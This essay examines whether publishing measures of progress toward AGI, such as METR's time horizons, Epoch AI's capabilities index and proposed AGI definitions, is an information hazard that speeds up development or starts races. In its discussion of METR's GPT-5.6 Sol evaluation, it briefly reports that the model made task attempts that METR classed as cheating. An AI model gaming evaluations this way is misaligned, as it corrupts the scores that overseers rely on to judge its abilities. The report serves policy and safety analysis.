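# Is Publishing Measures of Progress Toward AGI an Information Hazard?

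## What is being published, and what makes information hazardous

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most or all kinds of cognitive work. Definitions differ on how many kinds of work it must do and how well. Researchers have proposed many measures of how close existing systems are to AGI, including scales, test scores, indices and trend lines. An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A reliable public measure of progress toward AGI might be one, because it could help developers build AGI sooner, attract investment and rivals, or push competitors to take less care over safety. It could also help governments, safety researchers and the public decide when to take precautions.

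Suppose a small nonprofit has built a measure of progress toward AGI and run it on a dozen models. The scores fit what those models later proved able to do, and the newest score is well above what most outsiders would guess. The staff could publish both the tests and the scores, publish only the scores, brief a few governments, or tell nobody. It is not obvious which of these is the cautious choice.

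Evaluators already make smaller decisions of this sort, sometimes with the developer's involvement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

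### Bostrom's typology

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information, if it spreads or might spread, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This standard definition excludes false information, so it does not cover a bad benchmark that makes a weak model look strong, even though such a benchmark may well mislead investors and ministers. The worry about AGI metrics is greatest when they are accurate.

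Bostrom classifies information hazards both by how the information is conveyed and by the harm that results. The table lists the types relevant to AGI metrics. The first five describe how the information is conveyed and the last two describe the harm, so a single publication can fall under several rows. The AI examples are not from Bostrom.

| Kind of hazard | Where the risk lies | An AI example |
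|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific, detailed data | The items and answers of a secret test, which a developer could train a model on |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | News that some model has passed a test that most experts thought out of reach |
| Attention hazard | Extra notice for something already known | A table that picks out the one ability on which leading models score zero |
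| Template hazard | A pattern that others can copy | A developer's account of how its teams use daily test scores to choose their next experiment |
| Signaling hazard | What a statement or act reveals about the sender | A company's announcement of a record score, from which rivals infer how confident it is |
| Competitiveness hazard | A competitor grows stronger by learning something | A lagging company learns which tools bring out the most in a leader's model |
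| Enemy hazard | An enemy grows stronger by learning something | A hostile state learns which model is best at breaking into computer networks |

A competitiveness hazard can arise without ill will, as in Bostrom's example of a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more. Most of what people fear from AGI metrics in a commercial race is a competitiveness hazard, while the term "enemy hazard" fits a contest between hostile states.

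Bostrom argues that information already in the open can still do harm. An adversary who wants to do damage has to search a vast number of possible methods, and anyone who points to the potent ones shortens the search. This reasoning carries over fairly directly to AI, because a developer trying to build AGI also faces a search, for the weakness to work on next. Ideas can help in the same way even without details. The demonstration that a nuclear bomb was possible, for example, was useful to anyone thinking of building a second one. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because a person who notices the concealment may infer that the information is valuable. If an evaluator published scores every month and then abruptly stopped, observers could draw that inference about the missing scores.

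### What "publishing a metric" can mean

"Publishing measures of progress toward AGI" can refer to at least five acts. An evaluator may publish a definition of AGI or a scale leading up to it; the test items; the scores of named models; a trend or composite index; or the elicitation methods, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out a model's full ability during a test. An evaluator can publish some of these without the others. METR posts its scores, raw data and analysis code, but only about 15% of its tasks were public, according to a note on its modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). METR describes its elicitation methods in outline: staff try the model on a small development set, choose the software that gives it tools and manages its work, fix spurious failures, and then run every task in a larger test set six times.

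*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scale for AGI but no test. The scale combines two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, with six levels of performance, from "No AI" to "Superhuman". "Competent AGI" matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks; "Expert" requires the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" the 99th. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at "Emerging AGI", equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, but conceded that unambiguous placement would require a standardized benchmark. The writer Benjamin Todd observed in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the paper's 2025 update rates general systems no higher than "Emerging".

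That verdict predates the models of 2026, and there is no agreed procedure for revising it. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mind. Within hours, the AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, includes the exchange.

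Marcus had helped to write one such definition the year before. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems with adapted human tests on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, where 100% means AGI. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only those two models on their website. The definition specifies tasks that anyone can check by hand, with whatever tests are best at the time, and they stress that it is not a dataset or an automatic evaluation.

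*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objected to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on processing speed gets nine points toward AGI even if it can retain nothing new between sessions. Likewise, a model with full marks everywhere except long-term memory storage, where it scored zero, would stand at 90%. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. Developers hardly needed the score table to learn that their models forget. The table emphasizes the problem by showing a single column of zeros, so if it is a hazard at all, it is an attention hazard.

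METR's measure, the time horizon, expresses ability in units of human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; where it lacks reliable timings it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the time a task takes a human, the agent's predicted chance of success is

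P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)),

with *a* and *b* fitted separately for each agent. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance equals one half, which happens where log *t* = *a*/*b*. A horizon of two hours therefore describes the difficulty of tasks. It does not mean that the agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in that time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. When METR revised its task suite in January, it found a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The November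 update also included work that calls for judgment, where the models did worse. The models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

A composite index combines the results of many tests. The research organization Epoch AI computes its Epoch Capabilities Index by jointly fitting a logistic curve to each benchmark and an ability value to each model. This estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the data and makes success on a harder benchmark more informative. The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum, and Epoch AI set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI put the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at about 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. It found that the frontier had risen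 by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, which is not far from METR's recent figure.

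None of these is quite the measure that the imagined nonprofit holds. The 2023 scale and the 2025 definition both mark a point that counts as AGI, but the papers that introduced them rate only a few models, which are now old. METR and Epoch AI keep scoring new models, but neither of their scales marks the point that counts as AGI, so a horizon of one week or an index value of 162 doesn't show how far off AGI is. An evaluator who combined a credible endpoint with fresh scores would have something new to publish or withhold.

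### Measurement, harm and speed

Measuring a model is separate from publishing the result, and only publication deliberately spreads the information. Developers routinely test their own models in private. METR's stated policy is to publish a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind, so often only a few people know the figure at first. Publication can also be partial. In November 2026, METR released a heavily redacted study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Newsroom America reports the study's tentative finding as a twofold speedup.

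Even a result that is kept private can get out. Bostrom points out that military research produces information that an enemy may later get through spies, leaks or simple observation, so the research itself carries some of the risk. By the same reasoning, measuring progress toward AGI would also carry a little risk, even if the results were never published.

Calling something an information hazard also doesn't settle whether it does more harm than good. Bostrom catalogues the harms information can do but doesn't weigh them against its benefits. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because ignorance has its own dangers, often greater ones. He also notes that restrictions on information have historically tended to serve special interests, which gives outsiders a reason to be wary when insiders argue for secrecy. Almost any accurate AGI metric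 is an information hazard by his definition, since nobody could rule out every way it might lead to harm. That conclusion is too weak to guide an evaluator, who needs to know whether publication would do more harm than good.

The kind of harm also matters. Suppose METR published a finding that a certain model was unusually good at breaking into networks, along with the tools that brought out the skill. A criminal gang could use that model and those tools. This would be misuse of an existing capability, and it might not bring AGI any nearer. Now suppose instead that a new metric helped every developer find and fix its models' weaknesses. Even if no one had bad intentions, all the capabilities that depend on those fixes would arrive earlier, including the dangerous ones, and there would be less time to prepare. This second effect is usually called acceleration, the amount by which a publication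 brings forward the date at which a given AI capability exists.

Bostrom draws the distinction slightly differently. His "development hazard" covers progress in a field that makes accidents or abuse more likely in general, apart from any existing rivalry, whereas competitiveness and enemy hazards depend on who gains relative to whom. One of his military examples involves both. If a country is far ahead in weapons and its secrets leak faster as its lead grows, further progress may not extend that lead and may only speed both sides toward more destructive weapons. Much of the worry about AGI metrics has the same structure.

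The two harms call for different kinds of restraint. Withholding the hacking tasks and elicitation methods would help limit misuse. A chart of general ability doesn't help a criminal, so the case for withholding it has to rest on acceleration or on the behaviour of rivals.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that an evaluator should withhold a measure of progress toward AGI can be set out as follows.

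1. The measure is informative: it tracks closeness to AGI well enough for someone to act on it.
2. Developers, or the rivals of a leading developer, lack that information.
3. Having it would change what they do.
4. That change would do more harm than the information would do good.

All four must hold for the particular thing that the evaluator proposes to publish.

The first premise is only partly true of existing measures. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts it classed as cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regarded anything above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was then using. A rival could not plan much around an estimate this uncertain.

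The units of time horizon are also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

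Trends are more reliable than single scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. On this evidence, the rate of progress is more informative to publish than a single score. Companies can also use it to forecast. Epoch AI's fitted line, extended to the end of 2026, reaches about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176, and a developer could compare that with its own unreleased model.

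The second premise is doubtful for much of what evaluators now release. A developer can test its own models, and its rivals can test them too once they are public. Epoch AI takes many of its inputs from scores that developers and independent leaderboards have already reported. The premise is much stronger for unreleased models and for a measure that nobody else has thought of, so the imagined nonprofit has a harder decision than Epoch AI does.

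As for the third, information makes no difference if a company would have done the same without it. People fear that it might lead a company to move researchers onto a weakness, raise more money, or shorten its safety tests because a rival looks close. Whether published benchmarks become research targets is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a test and a trend line.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which compares harms with benefits. It requires some reason to think that faster progress or a tighter race is bad, and a judgment that the damage exceeds what regulators, safety researchers and the public would gain. That judgment is hard to separate from the first premise, because a more accurate measure is more useful to everyone who sees it, government ministries and competitors alike.

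The type of material published matters here too. Secret test items easily satisfy the second premise, since no developer has them. But training a model on them would mostly raise its score without making it more capable, and the main harm would be to the test's accuracy as a measure. Elicitation methods are a harder case, because a technique that brings out a model's full ability in a test may work just as well when the model is in use.

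## The argument that a good measure would be a roadmap

A measure of progress would speed up AGI most directly if it showed developers what to do next. The worry is that nobody could build a really good measure of the distance to AGI without also working out the steps that lead there, which would amount to a roadmap. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of an effort the size of the Manhattan Project, and they wanted public metrics for this purpose.

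### Surface area and the runway

Money doesn't speed up all research equally. Levin and Maas write that if the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. Once physicists had split the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium, working the metals and designing explosive lenses, separate teams could tackle them at the same time. Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how far a problem divides into parts that people can work on at once. A funder can more or less buy progress on a problem with a large surface area, but hiring more researchers achieves little when the surface area is small, because progress then needs a chain of insights that each depend on the one before.

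The runway is the period in which AGI has enough surface area for a very large project to build it within several years. Levin and Maas call such a project a sprint. It would compress a decade or more of work into about three and a half years, as the Manhattan Project did, or at most eight, as the Apollo program did.

They describe three scenarios. In the one they thought most likely in 2020, the field had not yet reached the runway and still needed basic discoveries. In another, the field was already on the runway, perhaps because enlarging systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would be enough. In the last, there is no runway, because a single cheap discovery suddenly makes AGI possible with existing machines. They thought this last outcome would be surprising, because the atomic bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider all took large-scale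 engineering. But those projects are famous for their size, and a list of them would leave out inventions that needed only one cheap idea. If the last scenario is correct, a measure of surface area would show no runway before AGI arrived.

### Six signals

Levin and Maas propose six signs that the surface area is growing. Some of these signs would help someone trying to build AGI much more than others.

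| Signal | What an observer looks for | What the details would give a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | A set of problems that would together yield AGI if each were solved | A work plan |
| Production function | How performance rises with computing power, data and training time | A guide to dividing the budget |
| Capital intensity | Whether progress depends on things money can buy or on rare talent | A reason to raise money |
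| Parallelism | Whether several approaches exist to each likely bottleneck | The names of the approaches |
| Feedback speed | How quickly researchers can test an idea and try again | Some help in choosing what to try first |
| Behaviour of key actors | Sudden changes in a lab's fundraising or a government's policy | No technical help |

The worry is strongest for sub-problems, because an observer has to write the list of them to judge whether it is complete. Levin and Maas concede a similar point in a footnote, where they say that if their criteria were fully concrete, everyone would already know how close the runway was. An evaluator could still publish the verdict ("the list looks about half complete") and keep the list private.

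Whether reporting parallelism and feedback speed provides a roadmap depends on how much detail the evaluator gives. Reporting that four candidate methods exist for long-term memory helps readers judge how far away AGI is, but naming the four and adding that one gives results in a day while the others take a month amounts to advice on which to try.

An outsider can gauge progress from the behaviour of key actors without learning any science. For example, if scientists at a leading lab admit that they wouldn't know how to use a much larger budget, the surface area probably isn't growing. But such information can still do harm. A government that hears of a rival's secret funding may start its own project even if it has no idea yet how to build AGI.

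### When a gauge becomes a roadmap

The clearest example of a measure that might also guide development is a score broken down by mental ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes one. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge of and control over its own thinking. An evaluator would give the system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and report the percentage of people the system outperformed. Burnell and colleagues hope the framework will be a "practical roadmap", and they want tasks narrow enough to diagnose a model's weaknesses precisely.

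Burnell and colleagues deliberately limit their taxonomy to what a system can do, leaving out how it does it. If a model beat only 20% of people at metacognition, its developer would know which ability to improve but not what to change. How much that helps depends on what the developer already knew. A profile would add little to what developers already knew about memory. But Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so a developer could well learn something new from a profile of those abilities.

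Hendrycks and colleagues, who scored GPT-5 at 57% on their 2025 definition of AGI, move from diagnosis to instruction when they discuss its zero on long-term memory storage. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal weights as it gains experience. That suggestion is the kind of guidance a roadmap gives, and they could have left it out without changing any scores. They also name groups that had identified other gaps independently of the score and were already working on them, including Meta on models of the physical world and the startup World Labs on spatial memory.

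*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes the rest of the way to AGI as mostly "business-as-usual research and engineering", which in Levin and Maas's terms comes close to saying that the field is on the runway. Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, put the chance of a score of 95% or more at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Neither the total of 57% nor the ten scores behind it imply any of this, because the forecast rests on a separate judgment of how hard each gap is to close. A funder deciding whether to sprint would want that judgment far more than the scores.

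An evaluator can even warn that something is missing without saying what. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root, so that one very low score greatly lowers the result. On working memory, GPT-5 scored 100 for text, 50 for combining senses, 25 for vision and 0 for sound. The ordinary average is 43.8, but the geometric mean, with a tiny number in place of the zero, is 1.9. If the evaluator published only the 1.9, a minister would learn that the model lacked something essential, and a rival would learn very little about what it was. But outsiders couldn't check the figure, and anyone with access to the model could look for the gap.

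A scaling law has the opposite strengths. It says what more resources will buy, but contains no finishing line. In Sam Altman's *Three Observations* (2025), the head of OpenAI writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the gains from spending more are continuous and predictable. As a formula,

I = a + k log₁₀ R,

where *I* is measured ability, *R* is resources and *k* is the gain from a tenfold increase. This is the production function on Levin and Maas's list. It tells a developer to buy more computing power, and roughly what to expect in return.

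Now add a gauge with a credible endpoint on the same scale. The factor by which resources must grow to reach AGI is

10^((I_AGI − I_now) / k).

Suppose that AGI lies at 100 points, the best system scores 80 and cost $1 billion, and each tenfold increase in resources adds 10 points. AGI would then take a hundred times the resources, or $100 billion at constant prices, which a rich government could afford. If each tenfold increase added only 5 points, AGI would cost $10 trillion, which nobody could afford to spend in a sprint. Developers who knew only the scaling law couldn't tell whether AGI lay at 90 points, 100 or 300. Since they already have the scaling law, a measure can complete their plan even if it contains no instructions for building AGI. The nonprofit imagined earlier would supply the missing information by publishing a credible endpoint and fresh scores.

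The calculation works only if the law holds far beyond the range where it has been tested. The most precisely fitted scaling laws also predict a model's error at guessing the next piece of text, which doesn't translate neatly into human abilities. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 almost everywhere but still scored zero on memory storage, as one would expect if closing that gap depends more on a new design than on a larger budget.

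The choice of horizontal axis matters for the same reason. METR plots its time horizon against the date, which shows how fast frontier models are improving. If the same scores were plotted against computing power, a developer would be much closer to knowing what to buy.

### Would the answer "yes" start a race?

Levin and Maas expect governments' incentives to change suddenly. In 2020, they argued, a government that cooperated on AI gained good publicity and gave up only modest advantages, such as better tools for cyberwarfare. AGI was remote and uncertain, and no amount of money would have let a government sprint to it. In their view, a sprint would become possible, with enough money, once research produced a roadmap. A government would then want AGI for itself and would also realize that a rival could sprint too. Levin and Maas describe this as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each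 side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. They expect governments to start early to forestall each other, even if they are unsure that a sprint is possible and even if none of them wants AGI for conquest.

The suddenness depends on Levin and Maas's explicit assumption that feasibility depends on a few theoretical breakthroughs rather than on inputs that scale smoothly. If Altman's logarithm is roughly right, there may never be such a moment. Each extra dollar buys a little more progress, and a government has reason to spend somewhat more every year. The dilemma is also less certain than it looks. If a rushed project endangers the country that runs it, each side may prefer to hold back as long as the other does, and good information about the other side could then help keep the peace.

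Governments act on what they believe about progress toward AGI, and they can be wrong. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what would now count as a pursuit of AGI. Levin and Maas judge that it mistook a primitive field for one in which a large push could reach AGI. An accurate public measure might have saved the money, but one that overstated progress could set off a premature sprint, with as much rivalry as a well-timed one.

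A government can also consider racing to build AGI without a measure of progress. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, recall that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project-like program to acquire AGI its top recommendation. More than a year later, Burnell and colleagues still found no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. A recommendation is not a funded project, but the commission made it without such a framework.

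Levin and Maas still favor open metrics. A public sign that the runway was near would act as a "fire alarm", giving others time to take precautions. It would also help democratic governments judge whether an authoritarian rival had secretly begun a sprint, and give them a reason to work together to keep that rival from finishing first. They think these benefits probably outweigh the information hazard, since governments would otherwise be guessing in private.

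Levin and Maas spend only a couple of sentences on that judgment and do not estimate the considerations on either side. The judgment also fits 2020 rather badly. By their account, neither the United States nor China then seemed to fear being surprised by AGI, so without open metrics few officials would have asked how close it was. A public measure would have prompted them to ask. This objection has lost most of its force since the commission's recommendation, and the case for openness is stronger now than when they made it.

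A harder objection is that publication lets each government know what the others know. An official who privately concludes that a sprint is possible may hope that the rival hasn't noticed. A public finding that it is possible removes that hope on both sides, and so invites the inference that Levin and Maas expect to start the race. A public finding that AGI is far off would calm both sides in the same way, which private guesses can't do. Open metrics therefore become less reassuring and more provocative as AGI gets closer. An evaluator can't publish only the reassuring results for long, because governments would soon learn to take its silence as a sign that AGI is near.

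### The 2020 test applied to 2026

Levin and Maas supported their view that the runway lay ahead with evidence about funding, which can be rechecked. They estimated that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peaks, equivalent in 2020 to about $80 billion a year. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $475 million a year to build. No AI lab in 2020 had even a few billion dollars of annual funding, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion each. Levin and Maas argued that Silicon Valley would have been investing far more if any lab could have shown that AGI was within sprinting distance. They also thought that the private sector effectively could not afford a sprint.

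Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) finds in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the capital investments of five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025, and are projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. The analysts TrendForce, who also include four Chinese companies, forecast $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion, almost exactly the 2020 price of a year's sprint, when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026).

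Shares of GDP give a fairer comparison across decades. Recent figures come from Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* and Klein's *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (2026).

| Spending | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% | Levin and Maas |
| Apollo, at its peak | 0.4%, or 0.8% for the whole of NASA | Levin and Maas; Berg and Ho |
| AI data centres, hardware and networking, early 2026 | 1.4% | Epoch AI |
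| Computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% | Klein |
| Projected US data-centre buildout, yearly average for 2025–2032 | 3.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |

Klein's figure includes ordinary business computing, which averaged 1.3% of GDP from 2009 to 2024. The increase of 1.2 points is still three times the Manhattan Project's share of GDP.

Much of the money is borrowed. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time, and describes a shift toward leases, joint ventures, private credit and separate companies that borrow against a single project. Lenders accept these arrangements because large, creditworthy tenants sign long contracts. They need to know whether the tenant will pay, and a measure of the distance to AGI has little bearing on that.

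Most of this spending doesn't go to AGI projects either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Part of that went to serving customers. But one lab's spending is enough to show how much has changed since 2020. Sacra, a company-research site, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier.

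By Levin and Maas's reasoning, labs that attract such sums have probably found productive ways to spend them, so the surface area has grown. This inference is weaker than it would have been in 2020 because the labs now have products to sell. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense. Such demand could justify a lot of building even if AGI never came.

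Whichever explanation is right, investors put in enough money for a sprint toward AGI before anyone had agreed on how to measure it. Individual test scores may have encouraged some of them, but the spending clearly didn't depend on a trustworthy public measure, and publishing one now can't set off spending that is already under way.

A government could still go further. Levin and Maas also defined a sprint as a program with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects, and by that standard nobody has started one. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Ten times as much would be $400 billion a year, more than three times the 0.4% share, which Berg and Ho put at $122 billion in 2025. A hundred times as much would be $4 trillion a year. Chips may run short before money does. Klein describes a tight supply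 of processors and memory, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that once the top labs hold a much larger share of the world's computing power, growing faster would require dramatic economic changes.

Berg and Ho estimated that a national project spending NASA's peak share of GDP, $244 billion a year, for three years could pay for a training run several thousand times the size of GPT-4's, about two years ahead of the trend at the time. They warn that preparatory experiments take time that more money can't easily shorten, the same constraint as Levin and Maas's feedback speed. Private spending has since used up some of that two-year lead. A government could most readily help by putting the country's AI computing under one organization, which Berg and Ho think would by itself bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year.

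As a rough estimate, if a published measure raised the chance of such a project by five percentage points, the expected acceleration would be 5% of that year, or a little under three weeks. This leaves out how the project would affect openness between labs and how a rival such as China would respond, either of which could matter more than the three weeks.

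## Whether published tests speed up research and attract investment

Most published measures are ordinary tests rather than roadmaps. The usual worry about them is that they make research a little more efficient and AI a little more exciting to investors. Ajeya Cotra described both effects in 2023 in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, while preparing to fund new measurements of language models at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. She wrote that good measurements might help researchers improve the design and training of models and might reveal commercial uses that attract money. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but still wanted to fund it.

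### How a benchmark helps researchers

Suppose a team has two ideas for giving a model long-term memory. A benchmark saves the team from having to invent tasks, decide what counts as success, and persuade other people that the tasks are fair. The team can try both ideas, keep the better one and move on to the next. Other teams use the same benchmark, so they can see that a technique works and copy it. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with people who use benchmarks in research, product development and policy. In research, a higher score was enough by itself for a new method to count as a success.

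Benchmarks can also shape training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. A benchmark with automatic scoring is a template for such tasks, and a developer can commission thousands of similar ones without using the test's own questions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, in which models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also passes on the researcher Beren Millidge's point that benchmark scores are rising because of billions of dollars in spending, as well as larger models and clever ideas.

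Researchers also compete for prestige. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's argument that when only record accuracy earns a high-status publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Prestige therefore draws researchers to the test but also makes them cautious in choosing methods.

Sponsors have long paid for benchmarks because they expect them to speed up research. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the US standards agency NIST spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge, because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Netflix ran a prize competition from 2006 to 2009 to improve its film recommendations. The sponsors' willingness to pay is some evidence that benchmarks speed up research, though neither sponsor could observe what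 researchers would have done without one.

ImageNet is the standard historical example. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) describes a benchmark of more than 1.2 million images, each of which a model must assign to one of 1,000 non-overlapping classes. In the 2012 contest, a neural network called AlexNet left the right class out of its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The result was hard to dismiss because every entrant had taken the same test, and most of computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. But ImageNet also supplied the large number of training images that a network of AlexNet's size needed, so we can't tell from its history how much a test achieves on its own.

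### Direction and pace

A benchmark can change what researchers work on without bringing AGI closer. Koch and Peterson note that several established methods, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after about 2014. They partly blame benchmarks that favored deep learning, whose scores rise reliably as models get bigger. If deep learning leads to AGI, those benchmarks brought it closer. Chess probably helped less, because in the 1960s it drew the field toward searching deep trees of possible moves, which suited chess better than most other problems.

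*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that a method can succeed only if it wins on the tests its field happens to favor. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites earlier work showing that research increasingly concentrates on a small set of datasets from a few powerful institutions. Most researchers will therefore probably ignore a new benchmark from a small nonprofit unless a leading developer starts quoting its scores.

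ARC-AGI's makers want it to move research forward. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as a set of colored-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. Chollet designs the tests to draw researchers toward abilities that current models lack, and he doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI.

For almost five years researchers made little progress on ARC, and early in 2024 the best score was 33%. That June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop opened a competition with more than $1 million in prizes, and the year's best entry reached 55.5%. In December OpenAI's model o3 scored 75.7% within the organizers' cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 partly on ARC's public training puzzles, which the rules allowed.

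*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) distinguishes between scores that stall below the maximum because the technology isn't good enough and scores that stall because few researchers care about the test. The prize raised interest in ARC in the same year that reasoning models improved the technology, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the prize. The slow years are more informative, because a public test of general reasoning, with an explicit invitation to researchers, did not set off a rush for half a decade.

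Developers now work on ARC. OpenAI described how two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, the current version. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available, and the other allowed compaction, which condenses old material to make room for new. Both would help with any long task, not just the test. But they were options that customers could switch on, and they didn't change the model itself. If ARC sped anything up here, it was probably the use of existing tools.

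### What developers already measure

The main objection to the claim that published tests speed up research is that large developers don't need outsiders to measure their models. OpenAI tracks how often its agents finish the research tasks staff assign. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures from November 2026. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Staff also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better choices.

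OpenAI also knows where its agents fail. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. This is the work OpenAI most wants to automate, and few outside evaluators could produce such specific results. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

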